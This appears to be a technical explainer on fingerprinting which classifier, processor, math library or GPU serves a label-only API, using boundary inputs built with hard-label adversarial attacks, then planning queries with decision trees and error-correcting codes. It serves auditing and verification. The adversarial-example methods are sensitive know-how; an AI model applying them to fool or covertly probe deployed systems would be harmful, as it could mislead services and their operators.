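The images on a straight line between a shirt and a coat look like double exposures. Their odd appearance may not matter to the retailer, but it mattered to Schlögl and colleagues, because a licensee using unlicensed machines could avoid detection by sending anything that looked like a test image to the licensed one. Most of their samples had a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image distortion, above 45 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of less than 0.6 percent of the full range of pixel values.

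When only labels are available, the tester can keep the change small by using a local model that resembles the candidates to choose the line. The tester runs the local phase on this stand-in, continues in the same direction until the candidates' labels change, and then bisects between the original image and the new one. At the prices used earlier, 300 local steps and a full 20-query bisection for each of two candidates cost 4.3 cents, plus the price of a few queries to find the far end of the line. This extends the 2021 method, which requires gradients from every candidate.

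Without a stand-in, the tester has to estimate a good direction from labels. Researchers have studied this problem in hard-label attacks, where the attacker sees only the winning label. In one such attack, Sign-OPT, the attacker tilts the current direction slightly and queries a point at the old boundary distance. If the label has changed, the boundary is nearer in the new direction; otherwise it is farther away. Each query tests one direction, and Liu and colleagues report that a single gradient estimate typically uses 200 random directions.

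Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, worked out how accurate such an estimate is. They measure accuracy by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the estimated and true gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For $q$ random directions and an image with $d$ pixel values, their formula for the expected similarity is very close to:

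$$\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}}$$

With 200 queries, this gives a similarity of 0.20 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, but only 0.03 for an ImageNet image of the usual size, which has 150,528. For the ImageNet image, a local stand-in provides a better direction than the 200 queries if its gradient has a similarity above 0.03 to the candidate's.

Ma and colleagues' attack takes gradients from local stand-ins and uses the target's labels to weight them. They measured the average change to an ImageNet picture after 2,000 queries and counted an attack as successful if the change was below about 12.3. The average against ResNet-101, a convolutional network, was 21.2 for Sign-OPT without a stand-in and 7.1 for their attack with one. The average against Swin Transformer, which has a very different design, was 53.4 for Sign-OPT, 39.4 for their attack with one stand-in and 12.1 with five. ResNet-50,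 a close relative of ResNet-101, comes first in the list of stand-ins for both targets, which probably explains why one was enough for ResNet-101. Liu and colleagues also say that stand-ins become much less effective when their architecture differs from the target's.

The latest attacks still need hundreds or thousands of queries to find a small change. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses no stand-in and tries to make the model give one particular wrong label. The attack tests each direction with one query and bisects only if the test succeeds. The median successful attack took 645 queries on ImageNet, 1,300 on CIFAR-10 and 2,188 on CIFAR-100. These medians exclude the attacks that did not succeed within 5,000 queries, which were 60 percent on ImageNet, 19 percent on CIFAR-10 and 70 percent on CIFAR-100.

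Most of these queries are needed to keep the change small and reach the chosen label. *GuidedRay* limits the change to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.03 for the CIFAR images and 0.2 for ImageNet. A tester who accepts a visibly altered image and any pair of labels can stop after the few dozen queries that bisection takes.

With a sample built in advance, the tester sends the unknown API one image and compares the label with the two already recorded for A and B. The tester could instead bisect the API directly and compare the position of its boundary with those of A and B, but that would take up to 20 paid queries for each line and send the provider a series of nearly identical images.

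## How is one model singled out from several?

A single image that two candidates label differently is enough to tell them apart. If there are five candidates, such an image may divide them into a group of two and a group of three, so its label rules out only some of them. Schlögl and colleagues therefore looked for one-versus-rest samples, which one candidate labels differently from all the others. They call a set of samples fully identifying if it includes at least one such sample for every candidate.

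They kept the local phase and changed only how they chose the gradient in the remote phase. Using the new rule on different networks is also an extension.

### Which boundary to cross

In each remote round, the tester sends the current image to every candidate and groups the candidates by the label they return. If the smallest group has only one member, the search ends. Otherwise, the tester finds the member of that group with the second-largest confidence gap and follows its gradient. By the time the image crosses that member's boundary, the members with smaller gaps should also have changed label, leaving only the member with the largest gap on the group's old label.

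Suppose an image has reached a point where A, B and E return "shirt" while C and D return "coat". In the table below, gaps are positive for "shirt" and negative for "coat". C and D are the smaller group, and D has the larger gap of the two, so the tester moves the image towards "shirt" along C's gradient. The last two columns show the result if this move raises every signed gap by 0.0025.

| Candidate | Signed gap before | Label before | Signed gap after | Label after |
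|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | +0.006 | shirt | +0.0085 | shirt |
| A | +0.004 | shirt | +0.0065 | shirt |
| B | +0.001 | shirt | +0.0035 | shirt |
| C | −0.002 | coat | +0.0005 | shirt |
| D | −0.003 | coat | −0.0005 | coat |

C now returns the same label as the other three, and only D returns "coat". Starting from the larger group would have taken longer, because isolating E would have meant switching both A and B to "coat" by lowering the gaps by more than 0.004. Isolating D took a change of just over 0.002.

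If the tester goes too far and raises every gap by 0.0035, D also changes label and all five return "shirt". When all the labels agree, the tester follows the candidate with the smallest gap, which is now D at +0.0005. A small step back changes D back to "coat" and leaves the other four at "shirt".

The image can also stall just short of C's boundary, because the steps shrink as C's gap shrinks. The enlarged steps from the local phase would help here too.

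### One path can isolate only two candidates

The signed gaps also show the order of the boundaries. As the image moves from a point where all five candidates return "coat" to one where all five return "shirt", E changes label first, followed by A, B, C and D. E is therefore the only candidate that returns "shirt" between the first two changes, and D is the only one that returns "coat" between the last two. Everywhere else on the path, either all five agree or at least two candidates return each label, so no image on this path can isolate A, B or C.

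The tester could still recognise B with two images from the path, one between the boundaries of A and B and another between those of B and C, because only B labels the first "coat" and the second "shirt". Schlögl and colleagues wanted one image for each candidate, so they ran the search again from a different photograph.

A new photograph helps only if it changes which boundary comes first or last. That can happen with processors because their scores differ through rounding errors, which depend on the numbers being added and multiplied. If every photograph produced the same order, the tester could not single out three of the five candidates, however often they repeated the search.

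With this method, the tester cannot choose in advance which candidate to isolate. Each run isolates whichever candidate is at one end of the order, and the tester repeats the method until the set is complete.

### What happened on four groups of processors

Schlögl and colleagues tested the search on all the processor types that Google's cloud service then offered. They sorted these into one AMD group and three Intel groups, based on earlier work showing which types they could tell apart. Because they had more than one machine for several of the groups, a search also counted as successful if all the machines in one group gave the same label and every other machine gave a different one.

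The networks were ResNets, a widely used convolutional design. A 20-layer network classified Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and a 32-layer network classified CIFAR-10. For each collection, the researchers ran one search from each of 400 randomly chosen test images. The first row of the table gives the share of searches that succeeded, and the other rows break down the successes by the group they isolated.

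| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful searches | 70.5% | 28.25% |
| AMD Rome | 29.5% | 21.2% |
| Intel Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge | 28.5% | 28.3% |
| Intel Haswell and Broadwell | 26.3% | 32.7% |
| Intel Skylake and Cascade Lake | 15.7% | 17.7% |

Every group was isolated many times, so the order of the boundaries varies from one photograph to another. The Skylake group was the hardest to isolate on both collections. If all four groups were equally easy to isolate, chance alone would produce shares as uneven as those on CIFAR-10 about one time in ten, and shares as uneven as those on Fashion-MNIST about three times in a thousand. The difference on Fashion-MNIST is therefore probably real, but the paper does not explain it.

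The shares also show how long a tester must keep trying. If a fraction $p$ of the successful searches isolates the group that the tester still needs, the chance of having found it after $N$ successes is:

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

For the Skylake group on Fashion-MNIST, $p$ is 0.157, and the chance passes 99 percent at 28 successes. Schlögl and colleagues divide 28 by the search success rate to get 40 searches. For CIFAR-10, they calculate 24 successes and 85 searches.

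The second estimate is slightly too low, because the number of successes in 85 searches also varies by chance. On CIFAR-10, 20 of the 400 searches (5 percent) isolated the Skylake group. At that rate, 85 searches give a 98.7 percent chance of isolating it, and the tester needs 90 to reach 99 percent. By the same calculation, a 99 percent chance of isolating all four groups takes 97 searches on CIFAR-10 and 40 on Fashion-MNIST.

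Successful searches on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 took a few hundred local steps, except for one on Fashion-MNIST that took 1,200. The remote phase took a few dozen rounds on Fashion-MNIST, but the number varied widely on CIFAR-10, where 15.3 percent of successful searches needed more remote rounds than local steps. That happened only once on Fashion-MNIST. Images that took longer in the local phase also tended to take longer in the remote phase, so some images seem to be harder starting points than others.

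With four candidates, a search that fails after all 500 remote rounds costs two dollars at the assumed price of 0.1 cents per query. On CIFAR-10, about 2.5 searches failed for every one that succeeded. If every failed search ran all 500 rounds, failures would add about five dollars to the cost of each finished sample.

Some pairs of labels appeared much more often than others. On Fashion-MNIST, "shirt" was one of the two labels on 137 of the 281 samples that the researchers sorted by class. If all ten classes were equally common, it would have appeared on about 56. It was most often paired with "pullover", "coat", "T-shirt" or "dress", all garments of similar shape. Sneakers were usually paired with sandals or ankle boots. The pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10, where the most common pair, with one processor group returning "airplane" and the others "ship", appeared in 12 of 113 samples.

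A tester could use this by starting with photographs from classes that the network easily confuses. But the counts cover only finished samples, so they don't show what share of the searches that began with a shirt succeeded. This makes them weaker evidence for choosing starting images than they appear.

### When the candidates are different networks

If the retailer suspects that the service is running one of five networks, it can use the same rule, but the rule's assumptions hold less well.

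The rule assumes that a step along one candidate's gradient changes all the signed gaps by similar amounts. If $g_k$ is the signed gap of candidate $k$, a small change $v$ to the image changes the gap by approximately:

$$\nabla_x g_k(x) \cdot v$$

The calculation multiplies each pixel's change by that pixel's component of the gradient and adds up the results. The resulting changes are similar if the candidates have similar gradients. The rule also assumes that a candidate with a larger gap has a more distant boundary, and that all the candidates are close to a tie between the same two labels.

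One network run on different processors meets all three conditions, because the weights are the same and the scores differ only because of rounding. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text classifiers. In its tests, changing the backend, the software that carries out the calculations, changed the scores but not the labels.

Different networks can violate each condition. In the five-candidate example, the step that raises C's gap by 0.0025 might raise D's by 0.004, and then both change to "shirt". It might instead lower B's gap by 0.0015, so that B and D both return "coat". The ranking can also fail, since a larger gap does not always mean a more distant boundary. Ranking the candidates by first-order distance would correct this error but not the differences in direction.

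These failures waste rounds but don't produce false samples, because the search ends only when one candidate labels the input differently from all the others. That candidate may not be the one the tester was aiming for.

Differences among networks also give the tester more freedom to choose which ones an input fools. Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, trained five convolutional networks on MNIST, varying only the random starting weights. They took four of the networks and 25 images of the digit 0. For each image, they tried to make every possible subset of the four return "9" while the rest still returned "0".

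Four networks allow 15 non-empty selections, and Khan and colleagues produced all 15 from every image. If the networks' boundaries came in one fixed order, moving an image along the path could produce only four: the first network alone, the first two, the first three and all four. In eight of the 15 selections, one network differs from the other three, either because only it returns "9" or because only it still returns "0". A tester with these networks could therefore isolate any of the four from the same starting image by altering it in different directions.

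The experiment is small, and all the starting images show the same digit. The researchers call their findings preliminary and did not try to identify an unknown model.

### Choosing the candidate in advance

Khan and colleagues chose a label for each network, then searched for a single image that each network would classify with its chosen label. Schlögl and colleagues suggested this kind of targeted search for future work on processors.

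The search minimises a loss with one term per candidate:

$$J(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big\| p_k(x) - e_{u_k} \big\|^2$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the list of probabilities that candidate $k$ gives to the labels, and $u_k$ is the label the tester chose for that candidate. The list $e_{u_k}$ has a one for that label and zeros elsewhere. A term is zero if the candidate gives its chosen label a probability of one, and it grows as the probabilities move away from $e_{u_k}$.

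Suppose the retailer wants to isolate network B from A and C. It sets the target label to "coat" for B and "shirt" for the other two. Initially, the networks give "shirt" probabilities of 0.7 (A), 0.6 (B) and 0.9 (C), with the remainder going to "coat". A's term is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$, B's is 0.72 and C's is 0.02, for a total loss of 0.92. Most of the loss comes from B, so the search can reduce it most by changing B's answer. If the search reaches an image with "shirt" probabilities of 0.6, 0.45 and 0.85, the loss falls to 0.77 and the labels are "shirt", "coat" and "shirt". These match the targets, so the retailer can stop even though the loss isn't zero.

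Khan and colleagues minimised this loss with a modified Carlini-Wagner attack, and used a modified gradient sign attack with a very similar loss. Both attacks produced all 15 selections. In a further test, the researchers gave each network in the selection its own randomly chosen wrong label, and the gradient sign attack again succeeded for every selection. An image that gets a different label from each of the four networks is more useful than a one-versus-rest sample, because a single answer identifies which network is running.

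The targeted search needs a gradient from every candidate in every round, while the 2021 rule uses only the gradient of the candidate it is following. This is a greater burden for a tester who rents the candidates than for the retailer. But a tester with $n$ candidates needs only $n$ successful targeted searches for a complete set, because no search repeats a candidate that an earlier one isolated.

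The equal weights in this loss cause trouble when the candidates are almost identical. Suppose four processors all give "shirt" practically the same probability $p$, and the tester chooses "coat" for one of them and "shirt" for the other three. The loss is then:

$$6(1-p)^2 + 2p^2$$

This is smallest at $p = 0.75$, where all four processors still return "shirt". The search would settle well away from the boundary, where rounding cannot change any label. If the tester triples the weight of the term for "coat", the minimum moves to $p = 0.5$, on the boundary. This correction follows from the formula but has not been tested. Khan and colleagues needed it less because their networks gave more varied probabilities.

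With only two candidates and two opposite labels, the equal weights already balance at 0.5. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, used this balance to separate copies of one network running on different libraries for matrix arithmetic, such as Intel's MKL and Nvidia's cuBLAS. Their loss also has one term per candidate, each with a different chosen label. Each term is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the candidate gives to its chosen label. The algorithm accepts any number of libraries, but they measured success rates only on pairs.

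They first took 2,000 steps with one library to approach the boundary, then up to 3,000 with both. On Fashion-MNIST, the search succeeded for 16 to 24 percent of images, depending on the pair. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded for 9 to 18 percent when both libraries ran on ordinary processors and for about 95 percent when one was cuBLAS, which runs on graphics processors (GPUs). The researchers attribute the difference to the convolution layers. PyTorch, the software they used, appeared to run the same convolution code for all the libraries on ordinary processors but different code for cuBLAS.

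Möller and colleagues had higher success rates on ImageNet, where the 2021 search had found no samples. They succeeded for 27 to 44 percent of images with pairs of libraries on ordinary processors, and for all 128 test images when one library was cuBLAS. Images that separate candidates therefore exist for large networks. The 2021 search did not necessarily miss samples it could have found, because Möller and colleagues used a different network, compared libraries instead of processor types, and needed only two candidates to disagree.

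They also ran the 2021 search on their own pairs. On ordinary processors, it found no samples for Fashion-MNIST and succeeded for 1.4 percent of CIFAR-10 images, while their method succeeded for 19 and 14 percent, respectively. On CIFAR-10 with cuBLAS, the rates were 67 percent for the 2021 search and 95 percent for their method. The test favoured the newer method because it accepted only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, a restriction the 2021 search does not account for.

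### Graphics processors and number formats

In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) extended the question to the GPUs that run most large models, so that customers could check whether a provider is using the hardware it advertises. One of their two methods uses boundary samples, which they call border inputs, and needs only labels from the service. The other needs the service's logits or probabilities.

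The researchers considered the 2021 search inefficient because of its two phases and its low success rate on CIFAR-10. They replaced it with a search that involves both candidates from the start. Let $y$ and $y'$ be the labels that candidates $F$ and $F'$ currently return, and let $\ell$ be the cross-entropy. The search changes the image to increase:

$$\ell\big(F(x), y'\big) + \ell\big(F'(x), y\big)$$

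While both candidates return "shirt", increasing the sum lowers the probability of "shirt" from both and moves the image towards the boundary. If both change to "coat", the next step pushes the image back. The search ends when the labels differ. The tester can instead choose a label for one candidate and push the other away from it, as in Khan and colleagues' method.

To isolate candidate $i$ from all the others, Zhang and colleagues propose a one-versus-rest loss. The subscripts in their printed formula are inconsistent, but their description in words corresponds to minimising:

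$$\sum_{k \neq i} \ell\big(F_k(x), y\big) - \ell\big(F_i(x), y\big)$$

The sum pulls the other candidates' predictions towards label $y$, and the last term pushes candidate $i$'s prediction away from it. With two nearly identical candidates, the two parts almost cancel, leaving only the difference between the candidates. With five, four terms pull towards $y$ and one pushes away, so the search tends to move all five to $y$ together. This imbalance may partly explain the difficulty that Zhang and colleagues report as the number of candidates grows.

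For longer lists, they compare the candidates in pairs and combine the results to estimate which is most likely. A list of $N$ candidates has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, or 6 pairs for four candidates and 120 for sixteen. Each search is easier, but the number of searches grows roughly with the square of the list's length.

The researchers first used border inputs to distinguish number formats on a single GPU. They adapted standard image networks to CIFAR-10 and ran each in seven formats, from 32-bit numbers down to 8-bit ones. The border inputs always distinguished the formats, even though no format reduced a network's accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points, a change a customer would hardly notice in ordinary use.

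Results on real GPUs were mixed. The search found border images that separated an Nvidia RTX 8000 from an H100. It also separated the RTX 8000 from an A100 in five of the seven formats, but not in the two 8-bit floating-point ones. It could not separate the RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti in any format. Those two chips have the same compute capability, Nvidia's version number for a chip's features, and similar numbers of matrix-multiplication units. Changing the version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips, also made no measurable difference in a test with one network on the RTX 8000.

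Zhang and colleagues explain these failures using equivalence classes, which are sets of configurations whose calculations give the same results. No input can separate two members of a class, so the tester has to treat them as one candidate. Schlögl and colleagues likewise put Skylake and Cascade Lake processors in one group.

Whether a border image works may also depend on the batch size, the number of inputs that the GPU processes together. Some images worked at several batch sizes, but not all. A tester who doesn't know how the provider groups its requests would need images for each common size.

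All these results assume that the tester has the network's weights. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether border images made on one network could reveal the number format used by other networks. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of guesses for a format that are right with the share of that format's cases that the guesses find. Random guessing among the seven formats would score 0.144. Images made on VGG16 scored 0.147 on the other networks, those made on ResNet18 scored 0.206, and those made on MobileNet-v2 scored 0.345. Border images made on a different network are therefore little help in identifying the format, and in the worst case almost no help.

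The paper's headline accuracy of 83.9 to 100 percent for real GPUs comes from a classifier trained on patterns in the binary digits of the logits. The 83.9 percent is from a test of the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B on 18 combinations of GPU, number format and software routine, where random guessing would be right 5.6 percent of the time. All the mistakes were among the nine combinations that used the 16-bit format FP16. The logit method also failed to separate the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti. For border inputs on real GPUs, Zhang and colleagues report which pairs they could separate but give no overall accuracy, so a tester who receives only labels cannot expect the headline figures.

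## How many remote queries does it take to name the model?

Once the samples are ready, the tester has a table of the label each candidate gives each sample. The tester then sends samples to the API and eliminates every candidate whose label disagrees with the answer. The number of queries this takes depends on how the samples divide the candidates and how often the API's label differs from the table. Suppose first that the served model is known to be one of the candidates and that every answer matches the table.

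### The smallest possible number

If each query has $a$ possible answers, $q$ queries can produce at most $a^q$ different sequences of answers. Each of the $n$ candidates needs a sequence of its own, so $a^q$ must be at least $n$, which gives:

$$q \ge \log_a n$$

The bound also holds when the tester chooses each sample after seeing the previous answer, because each query still has at most $a$ possible answers. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (Li, Liang and Mussmann, 2019) uses it to bound the average number of queries when all candidates are equally likely.

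The number of queries depends on $a$, the number of different labels the candidates give to a sample, which is usually far below the number of classes. A network may have 1,000 classes, but a boundary sample normally lies between two of them, so $a$ is 2. Two candidates then need one query, eight need three and thirty need five. A single query can distinguish more candidates only if they give the sample more labels, as in Khan and colleagues' test, which gave each network its own target label.

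### One candidate at a time, or half the list

Suppose the retailer has eight equally likely candidates, A to H, and a one-versus-rest sample for each. It sends A's sample first, then B's, and stops when an answer singles out a candidate. If the served model is A, this takes one query. If it is G, it takes seven, and H also takes seven because it is the only candidate left. The average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7)/8 = 4.375 queries, or in general:

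$$\frac{(n-1)(n+2)}{2n}$$

Now suppose that each sample is a halving sample, meaning that it divides the remaining candidates in half. The first answer leaves four, the second leaves two and the third leaves one, so the retailer always needs three queries. When the number of candidates is odd, the best sample divides them as evenly as possible.

| Candidates | One-versus-rest samples, average queries | Halving samples, average queries |
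|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 8 | 4.375 | 3 |
| 30 | 15.5 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 6.7 |

For the four processor groups that Schlögl and colleagues wanted to distinguish, halving would have saved only a quarter of a query on average, so they had little reason to look for it. The saving is large with thirty candidates. Halving can also reduce the number of samples that must be built, since three suitable samples identify eight candidates, while the one-versus-rest design needs at least seven.

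Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2023), in *Fingerprinting Classifiers With Benign Inputs*, give a formula for the average number of queries needed to test one hypothesis after another until one matches. With one query per test, the average is $(n+1)/2$ for $n$ candidates, or 4.5 for eight. Naming the last candidate by elimination instead of testing it would lower that average by an eighth of a query. Each added candidate raises the average by at least half a query, whereas samples that halve the remaining candidates need one more query only when the list doubles.

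Halving is not always best when some candidates are more likely than others. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 79 percent chance that the provider is honestly serving A, and a 3 percent chance for each of the other seven. One-versus-rest samples, starting with A's, then take 1.81 queries on average, while fixed halving samples still take three. The retailer can lower the average to 1.60 by sending A's sample first and, if the answer rules A out, dividing the other seven as evenly as possible.

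### Aiming for the middle boundary

The 2021 search stops when one candidate disagrees with all the others. With a different stopping rule and choice of gradient, the search could be used to find halving samples instead. This variant is derived from the published rule, and Schlögl and colleagues did not test it.

In each remote round, the tester still groups the candidates by label, but now stops when the two groups are equal, or differ by one if the list is odd. Otherwise, if the larger group has $m$ members and should keep $h$, then $m - h$ of them have to change label. The tester ranks the group from the smallest confidence gap to the largest and follows the gradient of the candidate ranked $m - h$, since those with smaller gaps should change label first. If all eight candidates return "shirt", the tester follows the one with the fourth-smallest gap. If five return "shirt" and three "coat",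 the tester follows the one with the smallest gap in the "shirt" group.

In the earlier example with five candidates, the halving search would have stopped at the starting image, which already divided them three against two.

A halving sample may have less room for error than a one-versus-rest sample. If the eight boundaries along a path follow a bell-shaped distribution, the middle two are on average about half as far apart as the first two or the last two, so a smaller error can spoil a sample placed between the middle two.

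Three halving samples can identify one model among eight candidates only if they divide the list in different ways. If the boundaries come in the same order from every starting photograph, every halving sample splits the list in the same place, and a second one adds no information. The tester can instead build seven samples along a single path, one between each pair of neighbouring boundaries, and send the middle one first. If the answer shows that the served model's boundary is among the first four, the tester next sends the sample between the second and third. Each answer halves the remaining candidates, so the tester needs to send only three of the seven samples.

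With different networks, the tester can choose in advance how to divide them, as in Khan and colleagues' targeted search. Six of their 15 selections divide the four networks into two pairs, and two of those six are enough to identify any of the four if they pair the networks differently.

### Choosing each query after the last answer

In practice, the tester has a stock of inputs that split the list of candidates unevenly and must choose which to send next. Maho and colleagues use a greedy rule, which picks the best next input without planning further ahead. After each answer, they remove the candidates it contradicts, score each unused input by how many candidates they expect it to leave, and send one with the lowest score.

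Their score counts families of models, because a tester may want to know only which original network a variant came from. Let $n$ be the number of candidates still on the list, $n_y$ the number that give input $x$ the label $y$, and $r_y$ the number of families to which those $n_y$ candidates belong. If the served model is equally likely to be any remaining candidate, the expected number of families left is:

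$$s(x) = \sum_y r_y\,\frac{n_y}{n}$$

When every candidate is its own family, $r_y$ equals $n_y$, and the score is the sum of $n_y^2$ divided by $n$. The table shows the score for five ways an input might divide eight candidates.

| Candidates giving each label | Expected number left |
|---|---|
| 7, 1 | 6.25 |
| 4, 4 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 3 |
| 3, 3, 2 | 2.75 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 |

The first row is a one-versus-rest sample and the second is a halving sample. The last two rows show that "most even" can mean different things when there are more than two labels. Maho and colleagues' score favours the input that divides the candidates 4, 1, 1, 1, 1. Li and colleagues define the greedy rule as choosing the input whose largest group is smallest, which favours 3, 3, 2. They also list two other definitions, maximising the number of pairs of candidates told apart and maximising the information in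 the answer, and both favour 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 here. If the tester has two-label samples that divide the remaining groups as evenly as possible, it needs an average of two queries in total when it starts with 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2.5 when it starts with 3, 3, 2. With only two labels, all these rules choose the same input.

Maho and colleagues also tried a worst-case score, which keeps only the largest term of the sum, and got slightly worse results.

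### Is the greedy rule good enough?

The greedy rule doesn't always find the best plan. For example, nine candidates could be arranged in a grid of three rows and three columns. One input gives each row its own label and another gives each column its own label, so these two inputs always identify the served model. A third input gives one label to the four candidates in the top left corner, another to the two beside them in the third column, and a separate label to each candidate in the bottom row. The greedy rule sends this third input first because its score is 2.56, lower than the score of 3 for each of the other two. If the served model is one of the four in the corner, the tester still has to send both of the other inputs. The average is therefore 2.11 queries instead of 2, and the worst case is three.

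Maho and colleagues point out that when the rule finishes in two queries, even the best plan could not have used fewer. If a single input could have identified the model, it would have had the lowest possible score, and the rule would have sent it first.

Computer scientists call such a plan a decision tree because each answer leads to a different branch. In *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, Hyafil and Rivest (1976) proved that finding the best tree, when each query has two possible answers, belongs to a class of problems with no known method that stays fast as the problem grows. For a short list of candidates, a computer can still find the best plan by working through every subset. Eight candidates have 256 subsets, and thirty have about a billion.

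For long lists, the greedy rule comes with a guarantee. If the candidates are equally likely and the best plan takes $C$ queries on average, Li and colleagues show that the greedy plan takes at most:

$$\frac{6 \log_2 n}{\log_2 C} \cdot C$$

The guarantee is loose. If the best plan separates 1,024 candidates in 10 queries, the guaranteed limit is about 181. If the best plan separates eight candidates in three queries, the limit is 34, although the tester never needs more than seven if each query eliminates at least one candidate.

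Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, cover the more general case where queries have different prices and candidates have different probabilities. Their algorithm costs at most $8 \ln n$ times as much as the best plan, and they note that improving on a factor of $\ln n$ is NP-hard. *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (2026) reports that a logarithmic guarantee is possible for the average and worst cases at the same time.

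Query plans usually perform much better in practice than their guarantees. Jia, Navidi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes*, tested related algorithms on artificial data and on the identification of toxic chemicals. The amount of testing needed was typically within 20 percent of a theoretical minimum when the algorithm chose each test after seeing the last result, and within 50 percent when it fixed the order beforehand. However, a fixed order lets the tester send all the queries at once, which is faster if the API is slow to reply.

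### Leaving room for a wrong label

Eliminating candidates is risky if the API sometimes returns a label that differs from the one in the served model's row of the table, because one wrong label permanently removes the right candidate. With three halving samples for eight candidates, every sequence of labels matches some candidate, so a wrong label leads to the wrong name with no sign of an error.

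The tester can protect against this by sending more samples than the minimum and choosing the candidate whose label vector is nearest to the answers. What counts is the number of positions in which two candidates' label vectors differ, called the Hamming distance. Dietterich and Bakiri, in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, give the rule for two labels: if every pair of vectors differs in at least $d$ positions, the nearest vector is still the right one after this many errors, rounded down:

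$$\frac{d-1}{2}$$

A table with a row for each class can combine several two-way classifiers into one classifier for many classes. The same arithmetic works with a row for each candidate classifier.

The table below covers eight candidates and seven halving samples, with 0 and 1 standing for each sample's two labels.

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
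| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every column has four zeros and four ones. Every two rows differ in exactly four positions, so the tester can correct one wrong answer. If the served model is F and the third answer is wrong, the tester receives 1001010, which differs from F's row in one position and from every other row in at least three.

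Two errors leave three candidates equally far from the answers, so the tester can tell that an error occurred but cannot name the model. Any six of these samples would also be enough to correct one error, because the rows still differ in at least three places after any column is removed. With the seventh sample, the tester can also recognise two errors instead of risking naming the wrong model.

Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*. For suitable list lengths $n$, including every power of two from four upwards, $n - 1$ columns are enough to make any two rows differ in $n/2$ positions. Fifteen samples would therefore make any two of sixteen candidates differ in eight positions, which is enough to correct three errors.

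One-versus-rest samples do much worse. Each candidate's vector has a single 1, in the column of its own sample, so any two vectors differ in only two positions even when the tester sends all eight samples. The tester can therefore detect one wrong answer but cannot correct it. If the served model's own sample comes back wrong, the answers are all zeros and every candidate is equally close to them. If another sample comes back wrong, two candidates tie for closest.

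### Asking the same question again

Sending the same sample several times and taking the majority is another way to deal with errors. Suppose each label is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The majority of five answers is wrong if at least three are, which has a probability of:

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 = 0.0086$$

The error rate for that sample falls from 10 percent to 0.86 percent. Stopping as soon as one label has appeared three times gives the same result with an average of 3.3 queries instead of five.

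The next table compares ways of identifying one of eight candidates at this error rate. In the last row, the tester compares all 21 answers with the labels expected from each candidate.

| Plan | Queries | Chance of naming the right model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 halving samples, once each | 3 | 72.9% |
| 7 halving samples, once each | 7 | 85.0% |
| 3 halving samples, each until one label appears three times | 10 on average | 97.5% |
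| 3 halving samples, 7 times each | 21 | 99.2% |
| 7 halving samples, 3 times each | 21 | above 99.6% |

Even in the second row, the tester seldom names the wrong model. That takes three or more errors, which occur 2.6 percent of the time. Two errors cause a tie, which occurs 12.4 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues mention an earlier method that adapts any plan designed for error-free answers to noisy ones by repeating each query enough times. If the original plan takes $C$ queries, the new one takes a number proportional to $C \log C \log \log C$.

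These calculations assume that each repeated query has an independent chance of returning the right answer. However, Schlögl and colleagues found that the same processor type always gave the same result for the same image. For example, if a service compresses every image in the same way before classifying it, and the compression pushes a sample across a boundary, the service will return the wrong label every time, so five queries give no more information than one. The error rate then stays at 10 percent, and the chances in the last three rows of the table fall to 72.9, 72.9 and 85.0 percent.

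Jia and colleagues call this persistent noise. In their model, the tester knows which entries in the table are unreliable but not what their true values will be. An unreliable entry never rules out a candidate. Suppose four candidates reliably label a sample "coat", three reliably label it "shirt", and the eighth could give either label. The answer "coat" then leaves five candidates, and "shirt" leaves four. To be certain of naming the right classifier, the tester needs at least one sample for each pair of candidates that the two reliably label differently. Jia and colleagues did not study classifiers behind an API, but a tester could look for unreliable entries by compressing or rounding each sample locally and checking whether a candidate's label changes.

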